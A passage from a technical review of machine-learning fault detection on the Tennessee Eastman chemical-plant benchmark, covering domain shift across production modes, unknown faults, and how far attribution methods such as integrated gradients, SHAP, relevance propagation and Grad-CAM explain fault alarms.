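The benchmark's publications differ on whether deep learning helped. The June paper states that deep methods consistently outperform classical ones, whereas the February abstract of *Supporting Information for Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) concludes that PCA and other simple techniques often do as well or better. The detailed scores support the abstract's conclusion. PCA's average F1 over the three data sets was 0.545, and 13 of the 26 deep methods beat it. The best classical method averaged 0.562 and beat all but seven of the deep methods. On each data set, a few deep methods outperformed every classical one, but the group differed each time and no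 deep method did so on all three, so an engineer would have to know in advance which one to pick.

### How a new production mode shifts the data

The simulated plant has six production modes. In mode 1 it makes 7,038 kg each of G and H per hour, and in mode 2 it makes 1,408 kg of G and 12,669 kg of H per hour. In mode 3 it makes mostly G, and modes 4 to 6 repeat the three product ratios at the maximum production rate.

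Suppose the cooling valve is normally 40% open in one mode, and a classifier has learned that a 50% opening with a steady reactor temperature means the cooling water is warm. At a higher production rate, the reactions give off more heat and the valve may normally be 50% open. The classifier would then report a fault in a healthy plant. Statisticians call this domain shift, meaning that the same label now goes with different data.

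Rescaling every variable to mean 0 and variance 1 within each mode would correct the problem in that example, but the relations between variables also change from mode to mode. Montesuma and colleagues compared the correlations in modes 1 and 2 and found that they differed drastically for some faults, including fault 15, the sticking condenser valve. By their measure of distance, mode 2 was the least like the others, and classifiers trained on other modes did worst on it. Modes 3 and 6 resembled each other, as did modes 1, 4 and 5, and classifiers transferred well within those groups.

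In *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters Through Flow Matching*, Montesuma (2026) used the same 17,289 simulated segments to measure the loss in accuracy. A convolutional network was trained on five modes and then assigned each segment from the sixth one of 29 labels (28 faults and normal operation). With each mode held out in turn, its accuracy averaged 79.18%. Guessing would give about 3.4%, so most of what the network learned carried over, but it still mislabelled about one segment in five.

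Results would probably be worse in a real plant. Each segment covers 30 hours, and the selection favours the largest faults and leaves out runs that ended in a shutdown. The original benchmark also rescales each mode with its own averages, including the mode held out for testing. If the 2026 test kept this step, even the network "without adaptation" benefited from data that an engineer would first have to collect in the new mode.

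### What adaptation adds

Domain adaptation uses labelled data from the old modes and unlabelled data from the new one. Many of the methods rely on optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to move the old data points x_i onto the new points x′_j:

$$\min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-x'_j\rVert^2$$

Here γ_ij is the share of the data that moves from x_i to x′_j, and the total leaving each x_i and the total reaching each x′_j are fixed. The moved points keep their labels, and a new classifier trains on them.

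In an invented example, a feature is 0 in normal operation and 2 during a fault, so the classifier draws its boundary at 1. In the new mode, the feature is 1.5 in normal operation and 3.5 during the fault, so the old classifier labels both as faulty. Moving 0 to 1.5 and 2 to 3.5 gives a total squared distance of 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5, while moving 0 to 3.5 and 2 to 1.5 gives 12.5. The plan with the smaller total assigns the correct labels in the new mode, and the boundary moves to 2.5.

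Montesuma compared 15 variants of this approach. Most first combine the five old modes into a kind of average distribution, called a Wasserstein barycenter, and then move that onto the new mode. The variants raised average accuracy from 79.18% to between 80.57% and 87.30%. The best one removed about 39% of the errors, and the runner-up reached 86.87% accuracy. Both accuracy figures have standard deviations above one percentage point, so the choice between the leading methods matters much less than the choice to adapt at all.

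Adaptation can also make a classifier worse. When Montesuma and colleagues adapted classifiers from mode 3 alone to mode 5, some methods reduced accuracy, an effect known as negative transfer. When they used data from all the other modes, every single-source method improved on the unadapted classifier.

A more basic difficulty is that the unlabelled data in these tests contain about 100 segments of every fault, whereas a real plant that has just changed modes would have recorded almost only normal operation. In the example above, the new points might be 1.4 and 1.6, both normal. The plan that moves the points least would shift the old fault from 2 to 1.6, and the new classifier would learn to label normal samples as faulty. The gain of up to eight points is therefore an estimate for a plant that has already had its faults in the new mode but hasn't labelled them.

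### Faults that are not on the list

Adaptation assumes that the old and new modes have the same list of faults. If a fault is missing from the list, a softmax classifier still has to divide 100% probability among the labels it was trained on. For example, a network with three labels might be given data from a fault that was not in its training data, such as deposits on the reactor's cooling surface. The output layer receives one number z for each label, and the values here are invented.

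| Case | z for normal, fault 14, fault 11 | Softmax shares |
|---|---|---|
| New fault | −1, 2, 0 | 4%, 84%, 11% |
| All three values lowered by 5 | −6, −3, −5 | 4%, 84%, 11% |
| All three values doubled | −2, 4, 0 | 0.2%, 98%, 1.8% |

The network assigns 84% confidence to a sticking reactor valve. In the second row, the values for every label are much lower, but the percentages are the same because softmax depends only on the differences between the values. The third row could be a more severe case of the same unknown fault. If the values grow in proportion to the deviation, the network's confidence in the wrong label rises as the plant moves further from anything in the training data.

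The simplest remedy is a reject option, where the classifier gives no label if its confidence in every label is below a limit. A limit of 90% would catch the first two cases but not the third. A limit of 99% would catch all three, but it would also reject many correct diagnoses. Engineers can measure how many it rejects on known faults, but they can't measure how an unknown fault will score. Calibrating the confidence on known faults doesn't solve this.

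Another remedy is a separate detector that learns only from normal operation, such as PCA or an autoencoder, because a new fault can trigger it as easily as a known one. Hartung and colleagues (2023) describe a further option, one-class classification, in which a network learns to map normal samples into a small sphere, and samples that land far outside it raise an alarm.

The detector alone doesn't stop the classifier from confidently mislabeling the fault behind an alarm. To prevent this, the system also has to check whether the sample resembles recorded examples of the fault the classifier chose. The dictionary method from 2018 allows this check, because if even the best-fitting dictionary reconstructs the sample poorly, the system can report an abnormal state of unknown cause. The operator then knows not to follow the procedure for a known fault such as a sticking valve.

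A healthy plant in a new production mode can set off the same detector because it also differs from the training data. Engineers can add normal data from each mode as they collect it, but until then they have to expect false alarms after every change of mode. The pilot-plant scores apply here too, since those detectors worked without a list of faults. With a mean F1 of 0.532, the separate detector is a sensible but weak safeguard.

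### Evidence from working plants

Hartung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that industry had widely adopted deep anomaly detection, but they named no plant and cited no source. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the 12% in the review, although companies may use methods they never publish.

Studies of recorded plant data provide better evidence. In *Industrial batch process online fault detection using machine learning*, Pennington, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on data from an industrial batch process and reported faster and more robust detection than typical PCA. The methods included autoencoders and a form of PCA that represents each batch as smooth curves over time, so the improvement isn't necessarily due to deep learning. The work by Fáber and colleagues, which has a co-author from the Slovak refiner Slovnaft, also shows industrial interest and access to real data.

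These results were measured, but not in live use, so nobody had to decide whether to cut the feed because of an alarm, and the detector didn't affect the data. None of these publications documents a deep fault classifier that ran in a chemical plant for months while someone counted its correct diagnoses, missed faults and false alarms. A vendor's list of installations or estimate of avoided downtime can't replace those counts, because neither shows how often operators were right to act on the alarms.

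## What counts as an explanation of a fault alarm

Suppose a classifier outputs "fault 14, sticking reactor valve, 93%". The operator could send a crew to the valve, cut the feed or wait. The message could look much the same if the true fault were one the classifier had never seen, so the operator needs some way to check the diagnosis.

| What the operator may ask | Does a label with a score answer it? |
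|---|---|
| Which readings led to the alarm? | No |
| What physically went wrong? | Only if the true fault is on the list and the label is right |
| How did the disturbance spread? | No |
| How sure is the model? | Partly; the score only compares the listed labels with one another |
| What would have changed the model's answer? | No |
| What should I do? | Only if the plant has a written procedure for that label |

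The explainability gap is the difference between what the classifier outputs (a label and a score) and what the operator needs to check the alarm and act on it. No single method provides everything the operator needs. For example, *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling, 2025) uses SHAP to find the variables that matter to a prediction and a causal graph to trace how the fault develops.

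### Explaining the model and explaining the plant

An explanation of a fault alarm can describe why the network gave its output or what happened in the equipment. Most methods explain the network's output. They produce attributions, which score each input variable's share in one output. Researchers often read these scores as explanations of what happened in the plant. *ABIGX* (Zhuo, Qian and colleagues, 2023), a paper on explaining fault detectors and classifiers, treats the variables with high contributions as the root cause. That works for a broken sensor, because the sensor's reading is itself one of the variables.

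This approach works less well for fault 6, the loss of feed A. When the feed stops, the controller opens the feed valve fully to compensate. In *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, Chiang and Braatz (2002) compared the recent behaviour of each variable with its normal behaviour. Fifteen minutes into the fault, only the valve setting had crossed its limit, and they named the valve as the root cause. By their own account, though, the valve opened because the feed had gone, so a crew sent to repair it would find it working.

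Elsewhere, the paper distinguishes finding the variables most related to a fault from working out its cause. Knowing the variables tells operators where to look, but someone still has to work out the cause. The search gets harder with time. Two hours into fault 6, 21 of the 52 variables were abnormal, and after 20 hours, 46 were.

The two kinds of explanation also need different checks. An engineer can test an explanation of the model by changing the inputs and watching the output, but has to know the true cause of the fault to test an explanation of the plant. The simulator provides that cause, and *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* includes expert notes on what caused each anomaly in real equipment.

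### Why a correct list of sensors does not separate faults 4 and 11

Faults 4 and 11 both change the temperature of the water entering the reactor's cooling system, fault 4 in a single step and fault 11 at random. None of the 52 variables measures this temperature, so no ranking of them can include the cause.

The variables that indicate a fault also change over time. When Chiang and Braatz started faults 4 and 6 together, the signs of fault 4 after three minutes were the reactor temperature and the outlet temperature of its cooling water. The controller then adjusts the cooling valve, restoring the reactor temperature. Ammar Khodja and colleagues broke down a detector's error by variable 162 minutes into a simulation of fault 4, and by then the cooling-water setting, XMV(10), contributed by far the most. They consider this to correspond directly to the nature of the fault. The result identifies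 the right part of the plant, but the valve is working properly and the cause lies upstream of it.

For fault 11, Gravanis and colleagues applied two attribution methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, to an LSTM classifier. Both gave the highest scores to the same three variables:

| Variable | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-water valve setting | 5.01 | 4.00 |
| Reactor temperature | 4.34 | 5.74 |
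| Cooling-water outlet temperature | 2.11 | 0.65 |

No other variable scored above 0.4 with either method. A method that uses no classifier finds the same group of variables. *Plant-wide fault and disturbance screening using combined transfer entropy and eigenvector centrality* (2019) measures how much the past of one variable helps to predict another. For a random disturbance of the inlet temperature, it traces a path from the outlet temperature to the reactor temperature and the cooling-water flow. The outlet temperature appears to be the source because that is the first place a sensor can register the change.

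So the list is correct, but it also fits the sticking valve. Zhuo and colleagues give exactly these three variables as the true root variables of fault 14. What distinguishes the three faults is how the readings change over time:

| Fault | Valve setting over time | What a crew should check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Moves to a new level and stays near it | Cooling-water supply |
| 11 | Keeps moving to follow the water temperature | Whatever makes the supply fluctuate |
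| 14 | Swings as the stem stalls and jumps | The valve itself |

Gravanis and colleagues averaged their scores over the first 100 samples (five hours) after the fault began, which removes this pattern. Their classifier recognized fault 11 with 99% accuracy, so it evidently used information that the averaged scores don't show. They call fault 11 a step change in the text but list it as random in their table of faults, and the attribution scores would not have revealed the mistake.

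### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers often conflate. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer was right.

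A network might learn to recognize fault 14 from an accident of its only training run, such as a slightly low reading in the product analysis. A faithful display would then highlight the product analysis. This would look absurd, and an engineer who saw it would know not to trust the classifier. Highlighting the cooling valve instead would convince any operator, but it would be unfaithful, and explanations that always match what experts expect can't reveal this kind of flaw.

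Gravanis and colleagues judged their explanations by plausibility. For fault 8, a random variation in feed composition, SHAP ranked compressor work and the separator's cooling-water outlet temperature highest, while integrated gradients gave the top ranks to the reactor's cooling-water outlet temperature and valve. They considered SHAP more informative because its two variables deviated further from normal operation. Those deviations describe the plant's behaviour and don't show which variables the classifier used. It may have relied on either pair, or on both.

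Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the answers, but the highlights wouldn't describe how the model works.

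A test of faithfulness has to involve the model. One common test resets the highlighted variables to normal values and checks whether the model's output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a test must be able to refute the explanation. It also cites earlier work showing that a method explains nothing about a network if randomizing the network's weights doesn't change the method's output.

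Zhuo and colleagues measured the plausibility and faithfulness of explanations for a neural network that classifies 14 faults. For plausibility, they compared each method's ranking of variables with a list of root variables drawn from fault descriptions and earlier studies, on a scale where a random ranking scores 0.5. For faithfulness, they started from a normal sample, substituted the faulty values in the method's order of importance, and measured how quickly the network's confidence in the fault rose. Integrated gradients scored 0.415 for plausibility and 0.886 for faithfulness, while a method that adjusts one variable at a time scored 0.584 and 0.723. Of these two methods, the one whose explanations would look more plausible to an engineer was therefore less faithful to the network.

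The faithfulness score is open to doubt. Resetting the valve while leaving the temperatures alone can create a combination the plant never produces, and a network's response to such a sample may reveal little about its normal behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and particular inputs, since a perfectly faithful one will probably never exist.

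### Readable models and explanations after the event

Integrated gradients and SHAP are applied after training to a network that nobody can read directly. The alternative is a model whose workings an engineer can follow, such as a small decision tree. Nguyen and Chioua tried to build a neural network with this property in *Interpretable Propagation Path Neural Network for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*. Each fault label depends only on the variables along that fault's known path through the plant, and the engineer can see which of them are active. On a run with fault 6, the network gave the right label after three minutes, and the flow of feed A and its valve setting were active in the first layer.

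The readable model classified 92.9% of the test samples correctly. That was 2.6 points below a graph network that used the layout of the whole plant (95.5%), but above an LSTM (91.4%) and a convolutional network (87.7%). These gaps are uncertain because there were only two test runs per fault.

Nguyen and Chioua argue that a readable model gives more faithful explanations than a method applied afterwards, which can only approximate the network. Jacovi and Goldberg would want this claim tested. Researchers once regarded attention weights as readable by design, until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

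Nguyen and Chioua also didn't test the path network on the hard case. They included only eight faults whose paths they could find in the literature, among them fault 4 but not faults 11 and 14. Faults 4 and 11 would probably have very similar paths, so the network would have to separate them by their behaviour over time. It might be able to, because one of its filters responds to falling slopes, which the paper links to random variation.

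### Contribution plots and smearing

Engineers faced the same problem with PCA. Their usual answer is the contribution plot. PCA replaces each sample x with the nearest point x̂ on the slab of normal operation, and the squared prediction error is a sum with one term per variable:

$$\mathrm{SPE}=\sum_i (x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2,\qquad c_i=(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

The plot shows each contribution c_i as a bar. Operators and experts commonly use such plots to look for the root cause (Wuyts, Gins and colleagues, *Fault Identification in Batch Processes Using Process Data or Contribution Plots*).

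The signal to a cooling valve and the resulting water flow normally rise and fall together. If the flow meter breaks and reads 3 standard deviations too low while the signal is exactly normal, then x = (0, −3). The nearest point at which the two agree is (−1.5, −1.5). The errors are 1.5 and −1.5, so SPE is 4.5 and each variable contributes 2.25. Half of the SPE is therefore attributed to the valve signal even though it is healthy, an effect called smearing.

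A healthy variable can even have a larger contribution than the faulty one. Suppose that, in unscaled units, the signal normally moves by 4 whenever the flow moves by 3, and the signal's sensor reads 5 too high, so x = (5, 0). The nearest normal point is (3.2, 2.4). The faulty signal contributes 1.8² = 3.24 and the healthy flow contributes 2.4² = 5.76. Scaling prevents this when there are two variables, but not when there are 52. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, warn that smearing can both highlight unaffected variables and obscure faulty ones.

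Reconstruction-based contributions are a partial remedy. They measure how far SPE would fall if the engineer could correct one variable alone:

$$\mathrm{RBC}_i=\frac{(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2}{1-(PP^{\mathsf T})_{ii}}$$

In the last example, both variables score 9, because correcting either one would restore the normal relation. A third variable that moves with the other two can break the tie. If three scaled variables normally agree and one reads 3 too high, the faulty one scores 6 and the others 1.5 each. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) notes that this method, unlike the ordinary plot, guarantees correct isolation when a single sensor is at fault, although its scores also smear. The guarantee doesn't cover most faults in a chemical plant, because they disturb several variables at once.

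Linear methods therefore have an explanation problem too. The contribution plot describes the model faithfully, because the contributions add up exactly to SPE, which anyone can check, but a crew that follows it can still check the wrong instrument.

Classifiers have their own form of smearing. Zhuo and colleagues analysed an idealized plant in which each of N faults shifts a single, different variable. The best linear classifier gives the variable shifted by a fault a weight of N/(2N − 1) for that fault, and gives each of the other variables −1/(2N − 1). With 20 faults, 49% of the total absolute weight is on variables that the fault doesn't affect. Zhuo and colleagues treat this as an error to remove, because they want to know why the sample counts as faulty rather than normal. But an operator may well ask why the classifier chose fault 4 rather than fault 11, and those weights are part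 of the answer to that question.

### Is the gap exaggerated?

There is a good case that a fault label such as "sticking reactor valve" counts as an explanation, because it names a physical cause, which a ranking of sensors can't do. If tests show that the label is nearly always right, the operator can follow the procedure for it without knowing how the network works, just as operators use a flow meter without needing an explanation of each reading. An experienced operator can also check the valve and temperature trends without the classifier. Engineers have also long worked with contribution plots, even though these can smear a fault's effect across sensors unrelated to it.

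This seems largely right for common faults in a familiar production mode. But unlike a flow meter, which an engineer can check against a known flow, a classifier cannot be calibrated against faults that have never been recorded. If such a fault gets a confident label, the operator will follow the wrong procedure. The trends help only if the operator has time to look at them and knows which of several hundred to choose.

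Still, some of the gap comes from missing measurements rather than from the network. For faults 4 and 11, the missing measurement is the temperature of the incoming cooling water. A thermometer on the inlet pipe would probably do more to distinguish these faults from a sticking valve than any ranking of the existing sensors.

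## Methods that score each sensor's share in the model's decision

Attribution methods take one output of a trained network, such as a 93% probability for fault 14, and divide it among the input variables. Each variable's score measures its contribution to that output, not whether it caused the fault. Four methods appear repeatedly in research on chemical plants: integrated gradients, Shapley values, layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient-weighted class activation maps. They differ in what they require of the network and in which choices the engineer must make.

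### Integrated gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to a reading is the rate at which the output changes when that reading changes slightly. On its own, it is a poor measure of the reading's share in the decision. When a classifier gives fault 14 a probability close to 1, a small change in the valve setting hardly alters the output, so the gradient is close to zero even if the valve setting determined the classification.

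Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by starting from a baseline x′, an input that carries no signal, and moving in a straight line to the actual sample x. They add up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

F is the output to explain, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the sample. In a plant, the natural baseline is a state of normal operation. A sum over 20 to 300 points on the line usually approximates the integral to within 5%. The method needs gradients, so it works on neural networks but not on collections of decision trees such as XGBoost.

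The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If the classifier gives fault 14 a probability of 1% at the baseline and 93% at the sample, the scores sum to 0.92. An engineer can check the sum and add more points if it is off. A variable that does not affect the network's output scores zero. Two networks that give the same output for every input also receive the same scores, even if their layers are arranged differently, which Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance.

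### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The players join one at a time in random order, each receives the change in winnings on joining, and the Shapley value is the average over all orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method (Shapley additive explanations) on this idea, with input variables as the players:

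$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all n variables, and v(S) is the model's output when only the variables in S are known. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive scoring method with all three properties: the scores account for the whole output, an absent variable scores zero, and a variable's score never falls when the model changes so that the variable contributes more.

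SHAP needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. Computing it exactly is difficult because 52 variables have about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ subsets. Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of them and fits a weighted linear regression. Deep SHAP is faster because it passes scores back through the network layer by layer, but it lacks implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows this with the product of three variables that all go from 0 to 1. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 each, but Deep SHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two variables first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it starts with the last two.

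A network can't run with a reading missing, so the engineer also has to decide what values to substitute for the absent variables. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common choices: random draws from the data, draws that fit the known readings, and draws that follow the causal structure of the data. A fourth choice is a fixed baseline, as in integrated gradients.

### Two sound methods with different answers

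Suppose a model computes f = x₁²x₂, and both variables rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 in the sample. The output also rises from 0 to 1, and the problem is to decide how much of that increase to attribute to each variable.

On the straight line, both variables equal α. The gradients are 2x₁x₂ = 2α² and x₁² = α², so integrated gradients gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1=\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac23,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac13$$

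Shapley values with the same baseline are computed by changing one variable at a time and averaging each variable's effect over all orders. Changing x₁ or x₂ alone leaves the output at 0, and changing the other as well raises it to 1. Each variable comes last in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2.

Both calculations are correct. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and both methods give zero to unused variables. Integrated gradients reflects the squaring of x₁ because it follows the function between the two points, while Shapley values use only the end points of each variable. The gap can be wider for a function that returns the smaller of two variables. If the first goes from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3, integrated gradients assigns everything to the first, while Shapley values assign half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, find it "somewhat subjective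 to prefer one result over the other".

Mathematical arguments don't settle the choice between integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that each is the only method that satisfies its own set of five axioms, and that the two sets share four. The fifth axiom for integrated gradients requires the scores to be proportional to the variables' values when the output depends only on the sum of the variables and the baseline is zero. The fifth for baseline Shapley values requires that raising a variable never lowers its score when the output never falls as that variable rises. Both sound reasonable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the uniqueness proofs for integrated gradients fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the result still depends on those assumptions.

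### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed this method for images. It starts with the score of one label and hands it back through the network. In the common "epsilon" version, each unit j divides its relevance R_j among the units i below it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

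$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{s_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(s_j)}\,R_j,\qquad s_j=\sum_i a_iw_{ij}$$

Here a_i is the output of unit i, and w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The method takes a single backward pass but needs access to every layer. As *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, its guiding rule is conservation, meaning that the relevances in each layer should sum to the label's score.

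If a unit with relevance 1 receives 3 from one variable and −1 from another, the variables score 1.5 and −0.5 when ε is close to zero. When ε = 1, they score 1 and −0.33, and a third of the relevance is lost. Some engineers want this effect because a larger ε suppresses weak and noisy scores. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses ε = 1 in the final layer and a different rule in the convolutional layers. The user therefore has to choose a rule for each layer as well as a value for ε.

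Unlike integrated gradients, the method can score two equivalent networks differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair, in which ReLU is the rectified linear unit:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two functions are equal for every input, and at (3, 1) both give 1. In f, the top unit receives 3 and −1 from the two variables, so the variables score 1.5 and −0.5. In g, it receives 2 and −1, so they score 2 and −1. An operator could therefore see different explanations for identical alarms just because the network's arithmetic was rearranged. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both functions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that exact Shapley values don't have this problem either.

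### Gradient-weighted class activation maps

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method for convolutional networks that produces a heat map instead of a score per input. It uses the maps A^k that the filters of the last convolutional layer produce, each with h rows and u columns. For label c with score y_c, it averages the gradient over each map to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted maps:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{hu}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_kA^k\Big)$$

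In the sticking-valve example, the filter's output was 0, 0, 2, 2, 0. If that filter has a weight of 0.5 for fault 14, and another filter with the output 0, 3, 1, 0, 0 has a weight of −0.2, the weighted sum is 0, −0.6, 0.8, 1, 0. The rectified linear unit then sets the −0.6 to zero. The resulting map highlights the jump but omits the evidence against the label, and its values don't add up to the network's output.

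Srinivasan (2021), in *Gradient-Weighted Class Activation Mapping (Grad-CAM) Based Explanations for Process Monitoring Results*, proposed Grad-CAM for process data, arguing that integrated gradients analyses samples one by one and ignores time. That objection applies to networks that read single samples. But when a network reads a window of 20 samples of 52 variables, integrated gradients scores each of the 1,040 values separately, which gives more detail than a Grad-CAM heat map.

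The coarseness of class activation maps is a serious drawback here. With filters of three variables by three samples and pooling in 2 × 2 blocks, each cell of the pooled map covers four variables and four samples. One bright cell could mean the reactor temperature, purge rate, separator temperature, or separator level, which happen to occupy rows 9 to 12. Li and colleagues rejected class activation maps for this reason. If the filters span all 52 variables, as in the network of Pal and colleagues, the map has only a time axis and can't distinguish sensors.

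| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Scores sum to the change in output; equivalent networks get equal scores | Baseline, number of steps |
| Shapley values | Outputs only | The same, if exact | What replaces absent variables, number of samples |
| Relevance propagation | Weights and outputs of every layer | Relevance is conserved from layer to layer, approximately if ε is above zero | Rule for each layer, ε |
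| Class activation maps | A convolutional layer | No sum rule | Which layer to map |

### Choosing the normal state to compare with

The baseline matters more than it appears to from the table. The PCA example with a broken flow meter can be calculated exactly. If x₁ is the valve signal and x₂ is the water flow, the squared prediction error is (x₁ − x₂)²/2, which is 4.5 when the meter reads 3 standard deviations too low. Shapley values and integrated gradients agree in this example.

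| Load | Readings (signal, flow) | Baseline | Contribution plot | Shapley values and integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0, −3 | 0, 0 | 2.25 and 2.25 | 0 and 4.5 |
| High | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 2.25 and 2.25 | 3 and 1.5 |
| High | 2, −1 | 2, 2 | 2.25 and 2.25 | 0 and 4.5 |

At average load, both methods remove the smearing seen in the contribution plot and assign the whole error to the broken flow meter. At high load with the same baseline, they score the healthy valve signal twice as high as the broken meter, a worse result than the contribution plot gives. A baseline that matches the load corrects this.

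So "normal operation" is too vague a baseline for a plant that changes its production rate. The engineer needs normal records from similar conditions, and there may be none soon after a change of mode. The simulator offers an ideal baseline that a real plant can't, because the 2015 revision lets users fix the random seed and run the same hours with and without the fault.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) prefers the model's average output as a reference, because a single reference input can be arbitrary. But for a fault classifier, the average depends on how many examples of each fault the data contains. The Illinois training files for normal operation and 17 faults have 8,660 rows, of which only 500 are normal, so an explanation relative to that average mostly compares the sample with other faults.

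An operator sometimes needs to know why the classifier chose one fault over another. Sundararajan and Najmi regard the baseline as a way to fit the explanation to the user's question. With a recorded sample of fault 11 as the baseline, the scores would show which readings lead the classifier to choose fault 4 over fault 11. If the classifier has no label for normal operation, there is no better option than comparing faults, because even at a normal baseline its probabilities must add up to 100% across the faults.

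### Correlated sensors and impossible plant states

For example, two thermometers side by side in the reactor might always agree and both read 2 standard deviations high, while the classifier's score is simply the first one's reading. If a fixed baseline of zero replaces absent variables, the first thermometer gets a credit of 2 and the second gets 0, which is correct for this model. If the replacement has to fit the known readings, each gets a credit of 1 because either reading reveals the other, even though the model never uses the second thermometer.

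Sundararajan and Najmi found this in a model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten variables. The model did not use seven of them, yet the version of Shapley values that respects correlations still gave them nonzero scores. Continuous readings cause another problem. If each value in the sample occurs only once in the records, any one reading is enough to identify the sample, so all variables receive the same score. Smoothing the data helps, but the scores then depend on the amount of smoothing.

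A fixed baseline avoids these errors but creates states that the plant never produces. In the high-load example, part of the valve signal's score comes from evaluating a signal of 2 with a flow of 0, a combination that a healthy plant would practically never show. PCA responds to it predictably, but a deep network's response to a combination far from its training data could be almost anything. With 52 variables, most of the combinations used to compute Shapley values are of this kind. Integrated gradients uses only states on the line between normal and faulty, which are probably more realistic, though the plant may not be able to pass through them.

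The engineer has to accept one of the two defects. The fixed baseline is better for checking whether a network relies on the wrong sensor, because it gives a score of zero to any sensor the network ignores. Even then, retraining the network can swap the scores of correlated sensors. The network may use the first thermometer after one training run and the second after the next, with no difference in accuracy.

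### Removing inputs and retraining

In *Explainability*, Agarwal, Tamer and Budman used relevance propagation to improve a classifier rather than to inform an operator. They trained a supervised autoencoder on the Illinois files, excluding faults 3, 9 and 15, and averaged each input's relevance over the correctly classified samples. They then removed the inputs whose average relevance was below a threshold, initially 1% of the highest, retrained the network and repeated the procedure.

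| Task | Inputs before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, single samples | 52 → 24 | 91.55% → 93.23% |
| Detection, with two earlier samples | 72 → 50 | 93.50% → 96.43% |
| Diagnosis, single samples | 52 → 33 | 81.90% → 83.15% |
| Diagnosis, with ten earlier samples | 363 → 235 | 83.08% → 88.41% |

The gains are useful, particularly with such a small training set, where each unnecessary input makes it easier for the network to fit noise. It is less clear how much relevance propagation contributed to them. The study does not compare it with removing inputs at random or by a simpler criterion, and the sizes of the hidden layers changed along with the inputs. It also describes the relevances as coming from the training data in one passage and from the test data in another. If the test data were used to select the inputs, the final accuracies are somewhat too high.

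dos Santos and colleagues did much the same with SHAP and found that as few as 10 of the 52 variables could match or beat the full set. This shows that the 10 variables contain enough information to recognize the faults. It doesn't show that the original network used them, because correlated sensors can replace one another and the retrained network is a different model.

### Explaining single alarms on the Tennessee Eastman Process

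Bhakte, Pakkiriswamy and Srinivasan (2022), in *An explainable artificial intelligence based approach for interpretation of fault classification results*, aimed to identify the variables behind each diagnosis. They built on the Shapley framework but computed the scores with integrated gradients, using the plant's normal state as the baseline. According to Gravanis and colleagues, who describe the method simply as SHAP, the study covered faults 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 14, which most classifiers recognize easily. These are also the faults for which an expert can most easily name the responsible variables, so they are an easy test of the method.

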